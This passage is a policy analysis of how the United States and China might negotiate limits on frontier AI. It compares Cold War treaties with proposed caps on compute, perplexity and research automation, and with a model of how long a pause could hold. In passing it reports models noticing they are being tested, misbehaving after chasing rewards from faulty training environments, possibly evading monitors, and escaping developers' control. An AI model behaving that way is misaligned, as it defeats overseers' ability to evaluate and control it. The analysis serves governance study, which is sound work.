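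This weakens the case for a sudden military monopoly, though less so for cyberattacks, which need no factories. Kapoor and colleagues are less convincing about automated AI research. They see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones, and in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. But much AI research is easy to check, such as whether a change makes a program train faster. AI could speed up that work a great deal without writing a publishable paper.

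If the lead is worth less than the Lowy Institute believes, the two countries can bargain more easily, because one broken promise would not decide everything. They would also have less to fear from having no agreement. Rough parity may be less calming than it was in the Cold War. In one model in Hatz's review, closely matched competitors in a technology race are particularly dangerous.

What governments believe may matter more than who is right. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, warns that a government could attack because it wrongly expected a rival to gain a decisive weapon. Mazarr thought in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to see the race this way. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and most Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

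### Companies, civilian uses and control

Private companies and other countries make an AI agreement harder to reach than one between two governments. Washington and Moscow owned the missiles they negotiated over, but companies develop most frontier AI, so a government that accepted a limit would have to impose it on firms that make money from the technology. According to MIRI, governments may let those firms press ahead because they fear that any interference would make them lose the race. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

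Companies might also make an arms control agreement easier to enforce. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and firms that would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or digital watermarks. Firms would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. Inspectors could then look for military systems without seeing everything else. The plan could fail if an army found an ordinary commercial model good enough, because a government planning to cheat would then have good reason to use one.

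Because AI has civilian uses, limiting it would require a greater sacrifice than limiting missiles did. Missile limits could save the superpowers money, but AI limits could deprive governments of new medicines, economic growth and tax revenue. Civilian uses also give governments more to trade, because they can share the benefits of AI in a way the superpowers could not with warheads. *Chips for Peace*, a proposal covered in Hatz's review, would have participating countries regulate frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies of essential inputs to countries that stayed out. On balance, though, civilian uses probably hinder negotiation, because they also make cheating much harder to detect.

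A very capable AI system might act on its own, which nuclear weapons do not do, although they can go off by accident or be launched because of a false alarm. A government that lost control of such a system would gain nothing over its rival. Competitors therefore share an interest in preventing a loss of control, and this interest does not depend on either threatening the other. Fearon sees a similar common interest in keeping AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists, though AI's legitimate uses would make that very difficult.

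The Lowy Institute replies that everyone shares the risk while only the winner gets the prize, so both sides race anyway. This is true if neither side can influence the other. Suppose each government thinks a project has a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe for everyone. Staying out does not protect a government if its rival will go ahead regardless, but both could avoid the danger if the rival would stop too and each could check that the other had stopped.

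Rivalry makes it harder to reach that point. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, expects competition to make developers careless about safety and security. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a faster, more open race could be safer than a slow one, because it would shorten the period when neither side knew what the other had. Her argument depends more on openness than on speed, and competitors usually have reasons to keep secrets.

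Boudreaux and colleagues argue, in a RAND study covered by Hatz's review, that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other. Tests had shown what nuclear weapons could do, so that vulnerability did not depend on anyone's opinion of them. The danger of losing control of AI could give Washington and Beijing a similar reason to cooperate, but leaders in both capitals would have to believe in the danger before a disaster proved it.

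## What could an AI agreement limit, and how fast would the limit go out of date?

Governments could limit the chips that AI runs on, the datacentres that house them, the computation used to train a model, what the model can do, how people use it, or how much AI research is automated. Hardware is the easiest of these to count, but better methods can weaken a hardware limit within a year or two. Capabilities and automated research are more closely tied to the danger, but much harder to observe without the developers' help. In late 2026, two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued publicly over another measure, how well a model predicts text. The internal figures they released suggest that this measure would be useful as a warning but inadequate as a limit on its own.

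### How long did Cold War talks take, and how far would AI move in that time?

Negotiating SALT I took about 30 months, from November 1969 to May 1972. SALT II took more than six years and START I took nine. New weapons also took years to field. The United States approved MIRVs in January 1965 and put the first into service in 1970, so talks as long as SALT I could have begun two years after approval and still finished before deployment.

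Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, the computing power sold per quarter would grow tenfold during a negotiation as long as SALT I, and more than 400-fold during one as long as SALT II, if the world could build the necessary factories and power stations. The estimate doesn't account for how efficiently developers use the chips, which matters at least as much as the hardware.

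ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, internal data and interviews with staff. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

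METR's figure measures progress only on well-specified tasks at one company, not AI progress in general. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the work but thought it was hard to tell by how much. thezvi points out that the acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included. A foreign government watching only public releases could easily have missed it.

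Test scores can rise even faster. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The test measures how well a model works out new rules, so a high score doesn't prove that the model could run a cyberattack or design a weapon.

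These AI figures come from laboratories, and an army still needs time to put a new model to use. Negotiators can also sometimes work quickly. In July 1963 they settled the Limited Test Ban Treaty in about ten days, though only after five years of talks and a decision to leave out underground tests. Even so, a rival would now probably finish building a weapon before talks about it ended, whereas in the 1960s a government could hope to finish the talks first.

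### Six things an agreement could count

| Unit | How outsiders could observe it | Relation to danger | What makes a limit age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales and customs records | Loose, since the same chips serve harmless and dangerous work | Newer chips do more, and better methods need fewer |
| Datacentres or power | Satellite images, waste heat, grid connections | Loose, for the same reason | More computation per watt; small sites become sufficient |
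| Training compute | Company records, or estimates from chips and running time | Closer, but it covers only one training run | Algorithmic efficiency; work moved outside the run |
| Measured capabilities | Tests on the model, including unreleased versions | Close, if the test resembles the danger | Models reach the top of the test or recognise it |
| Dangerous uses | Espionage, or the effects afterwards | Direct | Uses that nobody thought to list |
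| Share of AI research done by AI | Records inside the developer | Direct, for the danger of runaway automation | Changing jobs; growth in the total amount of research |

Chips and datacentres are the nearest equivalents to missile silos, but the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations that finishes in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips if each manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 of 2022 can do in practice. With cooling, those chips draw some 40 megawatts. If training methods become nine times more efficient, the same capability needs about 3,200 chips and under 5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary datacentres draw. Inspectors who started with a handful of giant sites would then have to watch many small ones.

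A hardware cap also limits capability less than it seems to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step up in capability requires multiplying the computation used. If a tenfold increase adds ten points on some scale, halving a developer's chips lowers its capability by only about three points. The article concludes that American companies could give up a large share of their computing power and lose less ground to China than people expect. The same arithmetic is a problem for arms control, because deep cuts in hardware would produce only modest cuts in capability.

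The same essay estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. A follower can use efficiency gains that someone else has already proved, and so gets more from the same chips. Two countries with the same number of chips might therefore not have equally capable AI.

### What happens to a fixed cap on training compute?

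Training compute tracks a model's capability more closely, because it measures the calculations used to train that model. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at C calculations, and algorithmic efficiency (the capability developers get per calculation) grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run at the cap would achieve what took C × gᵗ calculations at signing. If efficiency triples each year, a run at the cap after two years would match one nine times larger at signing. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to cut the cap to a ninth of its original level by then.

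Tripling each year is probably too slow for 2026. METR's finding concerns capabilities, so converting it to a rate of efficiency requires an assumption. The simplest is that efficiency gains now come twice as fast, which means a factor of 3 × 3, or nine, each year. The table applies the same assumption to both ends of METR's range. The last column adds an invented factor of four for computation that developers use when people run the model, for example to let it reason for longer before it answers.

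| Pace of efficiency gains | Gain per year | After two years | With extra computation in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| 1.3 times as fast | 4.2 | 17 | 70 |
| Twice as fast | 9 | 81 | 324 |
| Three times as fast | 27 | 729 | 2,916 |

The bottom rows show how sensitive the answer is and are not forecasts. If growing hardware budgets produced some of the acceleration METR found, the true rate of efficiency improvement is lower. If budget growth did not speed up at all, the rate could be higher, because efficiency would have to account for the whole acceleration. The factor of four varies a great deal by task, since long reasoning helps more with mathematics than with recalling a fact. But a cap on training does not limit the computation used for that reasoning, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026.

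Outsiders may also have underestimated gains in software efficiency. Epoch AI's *capabilities index* separates the gains due to larger training runs from those due to better software by comparing the trend in capabilities with data on training compute. On 4 December 2026, McCandlish disclosed that people generally overestimate how much computation Anthropic uses. If the compute figures for Anthropic's Claude models were too high, this kind of calculation would attribute some of the gains from better software to larger training runs.

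California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations to define a frontier model. Yet McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said that relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

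Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed the California law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish thinks the lower figure might cover more of Anthropic's models than of its competitors', because the company thinks it trains more efficiently. The tenfold cut would offset only about two years of progress if efficiency triples annually, and about one year if it grows ninefold annually.

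The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation, initially 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission can change this threshold as algorithms improve and can designate smaller models individually. This revision clause is stronger than those in most of the superpowers' treaties because one body can use it without asking every party to ratify an amendment, but no such body has authority over the United States and China.

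In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that the news looked "really bad" for most proposals that depend on verifying compute. One of them, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if dangerous training fits on smaller clusters. Anthropic's figure also covers reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, so it does not leave out an expensive stage.

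Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models, such as the Mythos and Fable versions of Claude, may have used more, since the claim covered only "most" models. That is a fair reading, and it means that a 10²⁶ limit may still cover some of the most powerful systems, but it would be a weak foundation for a treaty. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run. Developers still need enormous amounts of computation for experiments and for generating training data, but a limit on single runs would not count either.

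### Tests of capability, and rules about use

Limiting what a model can do avoids the efficiency problem because the limit applies however the model was built, but tests become less useful as models approach the top score. Understanding AI illustrates this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent that year, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't memorized the answer key can hardly score much above 93 percent, and a treaty limit of 95 percent would have allowed every model built so far.

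Combining many tests into one index, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, delays the problem because its compilers can add harder tests as AI systems approach top scores on the old ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dates the speedup to April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

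An index is still an imprecise way to enforce a ceiling. Epoch's score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 154, with a margin of error from about 151.5 to 158.4. On Anthropic's own version of the index, 6.9 points separate its best released model from its best internal one. If the two indexes have similar margins of error, a government could accuse its rival of being a generation over the limit, and the rival could claim to be under it. The parties would also have to agree on the setup as well as the test, since GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores are 30 points apart.

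Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A broad score doesn't show which abilities produced it. A model that is mediocre at most things but excellent at breaking into computers could fall below a general limit, so negotiators would want separate tests for the dangers they care about most.

Rules about use do not need such measurements. Like the Incidents at Sea agreement, a promise that humans will make every decision to launch nuclear weapons would not go out of date as equipment changed. But a rule about use is hard to check in advance, and it cannot help if a developer loses control of a system before anyone uses it.

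### How much of the research do machines do?

The most direct way to prevent an intelligence recursion would be to limit the automation of AI research. Anthropic began publishing a measure of this automation in September 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development since August and had taken part in more than 90 percent of it.

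The gap between those two numbers shows how much depends on the definition. Someone has to decide whether Claude is leading a task or only helping, and a developer near a 30 percent limit could assign a nominal human leader to each project. The share also leaves out volume. If total research triples while the share stays at 26 percent, machines are leading three times as much research as before.

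Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, objects to measures of automation for a different reason. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, he argues that the crucial change could come from AI contributing to just one part of AI development, research on better ways to pretrain models. A company might automate most of its routine programming without much danger, while AI could contribute to a crucial pretraining insight and barely raise the usual measures of automation. He thinks an avalanche of such advances is conceivable as early as 2027.

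Anthropic also reported that it supervised more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once. Monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. In one week in July, 6 percent of the computation for AI research and development went to safety work. A treaty could set minimums for monitoring and for safety's share of computation, but only people with access to a company's records could check whether it met them.

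### OpenAI's proposal for a limit based on perplexity

Pachocki's alternative is to measure the model before most of the training that makes it useful. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text and computer code. Developers then give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the loss is

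L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

and perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. One that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation data, the company's internal code. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics once it had a model at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token. That small change separates an early chatbot from a system that solves open mathematical problems.

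Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written-out reasoning.

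Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move as the safeguards improved. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity but gave no number for the first limit.

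Perplexity is appealing because it has kept working while other tests have stopped being useful. Using it doesn't require a list of dangerous abilities drawn up in advance. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them a chance to stop early. Tenobrus, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considered it a much better basis for pacing AI development than compute, since much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes that comment and agrees that the measure is useful, but notes that scores vary with the training data and with how a model divides text into tokens.

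International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. There is little time to add these details. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. Another drop of the same size would bring OpenAI's loss almost to 0.70.

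Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, since some text is unpredictable even in principle. What a limit means depends on this floor. If the floor is 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of the removable loss. If it is 0.40, the same move removes 17 percent. Smaller improvements should bring larger advances as models approach the floor, so later limits would have to be closer together, but nobody can yet calculate how close.

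### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed the losses of Anthropic's own models, praised OpenAI for releasing its figures and explained why he would not base a limit on such figures. The table gives some of his numbers, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

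| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

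The two companies' loss values are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's advice to compare only the shapes of the curves. The capability scores are on one scale, but Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations.

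Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have practically the same loss, but their scores range from 127 to 149. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. thezvi similarly observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly equal losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. So a limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would probably have allowed most of what OpenAI built over those years, including its first reasoning models.

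This objection holds for a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had already admitted the weakness and asked for "other measurements" too. Loss and capability move together over long stretches, as the top and bottom of each company's list show, but they diverge over a generation or two, which is the range in which a limit would have to work. METR found on 24 November that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the capability index. A series of limits set at equal intervals of loss would therefore allow uneven jumps in capability.

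The second objection is that developers could game a measure based on loss. A developer could make its loss look worse by changing the end of pretraining, adding other training goals, or neglecting the format of the evaluation data, all without making the finished product worse. Because customers pay for capability rather than low loss, a company that wanted a worse score on a capability index would have to spoil its product or lie.

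Kaplan is persuasive about the incentive to corrupt the loss figure, but he also calls loss an excellent research tool that forecasts how strong a model will be. A company that corrupted the figure would damage its own forecasts unless it kept an accurate version, which an inspector inside the company could ask for.

Finally, Kaplan worries that developers could respond to a cap on pretraining by applying far more reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model, or even by slipping ordinary text prediction into the later stage of training. He thinks the extra reinforcement learning would be more dangerous, because heavy optimisation magnifies any mistake in the rewards and teaches models to chase scores. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has linked some recent misbehaviour to faulty ones.

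Kaplan's evidence is a comparison of four Claude models that went through later training together. The larger pretrained models behaved better on an automated audit where lower scores mean less misbehaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But this is only four models from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was in a test. OpenAI has a reason to fear the opposite, since models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan answers that the monitors will get stronger too. Neither company has evidence that settles which kind of training is riskier.

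Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index measured after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and check models the public cannot see. His preferred index does not obviously favour Anthropic, which by its own figures is ahead of OpenAI and so would reach a common ceiling first.

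He also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Unlike a compute cap, a fixed wait becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. If a company produces a new model every 180 days, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by a third. If the cycle shrinks to 90 days, the same wait lengthens it by two-thirds, provided the company cannot make up the time with its older models.

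### Is this launcher counting again?

A limit on loss would resemble SALT I's limit on launchers. Both apply to something basic and countable, and neither covers what engineers add later. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's capability without changing its loss, much as MIRVs multiplied warheads without adding silos. Kaplan's fear that developers would turn to heavier reinforcement learning resembles Gerard Smith's 1969 warning about diverting the arms race into the permitted channels.

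START I counted each new type of missile as carrying the most warheads it had been tested with. AI developers could adapt this rule by treating each pretrained model as if it already had the highest capability anyone had achieved with a model of that quality. GPT-4o, for example, would have counted as having a capability score of 149 once o3 existed. The rule would be cautious, but it would need constant revision. A missile's throw weight physically limits how many warheads it can carry, but nobody has found an equivalent limit on how much capability reinforcement learning can add.

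A limit on a model's loss would be harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, because satellites can't observe loss. It is a number in a company's files, and it depends on a private set of text. Washington and Beijing would need a common set of test data that neither had trained on, and a way for inspectors to test a model on it without seeing or copying the model. OpenAI thinks developers can find comparable measures if they commit to transparency, but it was writing about competitors who buy the same chips and hire each other's staff.

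The negotiators of 1972 disagreed about strategy, but both sides also understood what one more missile could do to a city. Even the scientist who proposes using loss as the measure can't say which new abilities will come with a loss of 0.70. A government deciding whether to accept that limit wouldn't know what it was giving up or what it was avoiding, and at the pace of 2026 it would have a few months to decide before one of the companies reached the limit.

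## How long could an AI agreement hold before it had to be renegotiated?

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on what to measure, their agreement would start to become outdated as soon as they signed it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that pause frontier AI together and estimates when cheating would become too tempting for the pause to last. In the main example, the pause lasts about 19 months. The inputs are invented, however, and Gan's variations on them give results ranging from a pause that never holds to one that lasts more than two and a half years. All of these are well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal for a US-China deal published in July 2026.

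### Why the response window shrinks

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up know-how from the leader. Diffusion is quick while the gap is wide and fades as the follower draws level, because there is less left to learn. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

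T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. In Gan's example diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap a month, and at first it supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. The formula then gives about 16 months. It holds the follower's computing power constant, though, and growth during the chase shortens the time to 12 months. A six-month lead therefore gives the leader about a year to respond.

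If both countries stop making their models more capable but continue safety research, the gap between them stays the same. They keep installing chips, however, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that began to cheat in month 24 would do its own research four times as fast as one that began on the first day, and would catch up in 5.74 months. The response window would have shrunk by more than half while both countries were complying with the agreement.

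### When monitoring costs more than the pause is worth

Gan then asks whether both governments would still choose to keep the pause. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and its rival, which is still pausing, gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both countries get 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is q, cheating gives an average payoff of 1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q). This is less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause when q is above about 0.32.

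Inspectors have only the response window to detect cheating. If they make an average of m findings a month, their chance of making at least one in w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Keeping that chance at 0.32 requires m = 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring required. Monitoring reduces the value of the pause to each country by 27 × m. Since the pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The required monitoring reaches that limit when the window is 6.89 months, and the follower's window shrinks to that length in month 18.9.

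| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring costs (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Deterrence in this example is weak, since a cheat would still succeed about two times in three. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because the model's governments care only about average payoffs. A government that wanted to cut a cheat's chance of success to one in ten would need about 0.19 findings a month even on the first day, more than three times the rate either side would pay for.

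Gan also treats overtaking the leader as decisive. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the idle leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The 18.9-month limit therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to disarm or coerce its rival.

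### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
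| Rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Rivals are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so worth more to both sides, who will then pay for more monitoring and have less to gain by cheating. When monitoring costs half as much, the date of 31.8 is when the time left in the three-year pause becomes shorter than the time the follower would need to catch up.

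Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind Plan A. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without data, and none of the dates is a forecast.

Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months is easier to check, and it falls between two growth rates from Epoch AI. Quarterly chip sales double every nine months, while capacity to run AI agents grows 4.6-fold a year, or doubles about every five and a half months. With a nine-month doubling, and with the model refitted to the same starting conditions, the date moves from month 18.9 to about month 27. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would stop the window from shrinking in the model. But better algorithms would have the same effect as more chips, and the model doesn't account for any that researchers discover during the pause.

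The diffusion figure of 81 percent may be too high for China. The lag fits ChinaTalk's estimate, but ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would only about double if China could not follow American developers. At 81 percent, losing diffusion would add almost ten months to the lag in a single year. A smaller share means China does more of its own research, which does not fade as China catches up. With a share of 61 percent, Gan's date falls to month 8, and with 41 percent, to month 2.5.

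A more dangerous race doesn't necessarily make the pause last longer, either. The payoffs above assume a 40 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. In Gan's simulation of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chance is 80 percent. With that much risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race, even after catching a rival cheating, so its threat to restart it isn't credible. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible, but the pause can then hold only until month 10.4.

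### Plan A's five years

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the plan is adopted. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit datacentres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, estimates that the necessary monitoring technology is one or two years away.

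Others want a much longer halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that might delay superintelligence for decades. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan's designers prefer a temporary pause because they think a permanent one would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, and that the risk of someone building superintelligence in secret would grow the longer it lasted. Gan's model describes how that risk could grow. But Plan A's own pause has no firm end, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its designers, accepts in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that it could continue indefinitely if nobody had worked out how to make superintelligence safe.

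A five-year agreement would last more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows. By month 59, the follower would need only about five weeks to catch up, and monitoring would remain worthwhile only if it cost about a sixth of Gan's figure.

This comparison is a little unfair to Plan A, because Gan's cheating follower can use its whole research programme, while under Plan A it could use only the chips it had hidden. In the model, each halving of a cheat's computing power extends the pause by six months, because growth takes that long to make up the loss. If the follower could hide only 4 percent of its chips, a five-year pause could hold until about month 47. For the pause to last all five years, inspectors would have to be confident that the follower was hiding no more than about 2 percent, and the leader would have to be equally unable to cheat.

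Two other features of Plan A would make its pause shorter. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A's begins at a level where each chip does ten times as much research in the same model. Plan A would also make AI research transparent, which should help inspectors but would narrow the gap between the two countries. When the gap is small, a country has less time to respond if the other breaks out of the agreement.

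### How should the limits end?

A pause also needs a rule for deciding when it has achieved its purpose, and older treaties offer little help. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a July workshop paper, surveyed nine agreements, including START I, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None of them set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

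Lennart Finke imagines a cap on training compute signed by China and the members of NATO, which they would raise in steps as the danger fell. He judges possible conditions for raising it by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- accuracy, or whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies and governments try to manipulate it;
- sovereignty, or whether a government that changes its mind can still get out;
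- verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that the parties have met the condition;
- precedent in earlier treaties.

The grades in the table are Finke's.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers get larger projects ready for the day the limit expires |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants to keep the limit causes an incident |
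| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Companies work on meeting the condition, whether or not this reduces the danger |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | A country whose membership is required refuses to join |

His high grade for verifying that no incidents have occurred looks generous, because he also points out that people may disagree about whether an AI system or its user caused a harm.

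Finke recommends a fixed period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He borrows this approach from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. But because AI develops much faster, he would impose the limits first and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later. The plan is weakest in year five, when a government could end the cap by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing the extension.

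Members could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke is thinking of a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, that obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a datacentre for them. The fastest that anyone has built a frontier datacentre so far is around four months, so members who gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time it finished. Four months is short by treaty standards. Of 86 agreements in an earlier study, about 28 percent had shorter notice periods, and both the ABM Treaty and START I required six months.

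A four-month notice period would be too long if a member broke the agreement. If the leader had to serve out the notice before restarting, this would be a four-month delay in responding in Gan's model, and the last date on which the pause could hold would move from month 18.9 to about month 4. An agreement would therefore need a separate right to suspend the limits immediately after a confirmed violation.

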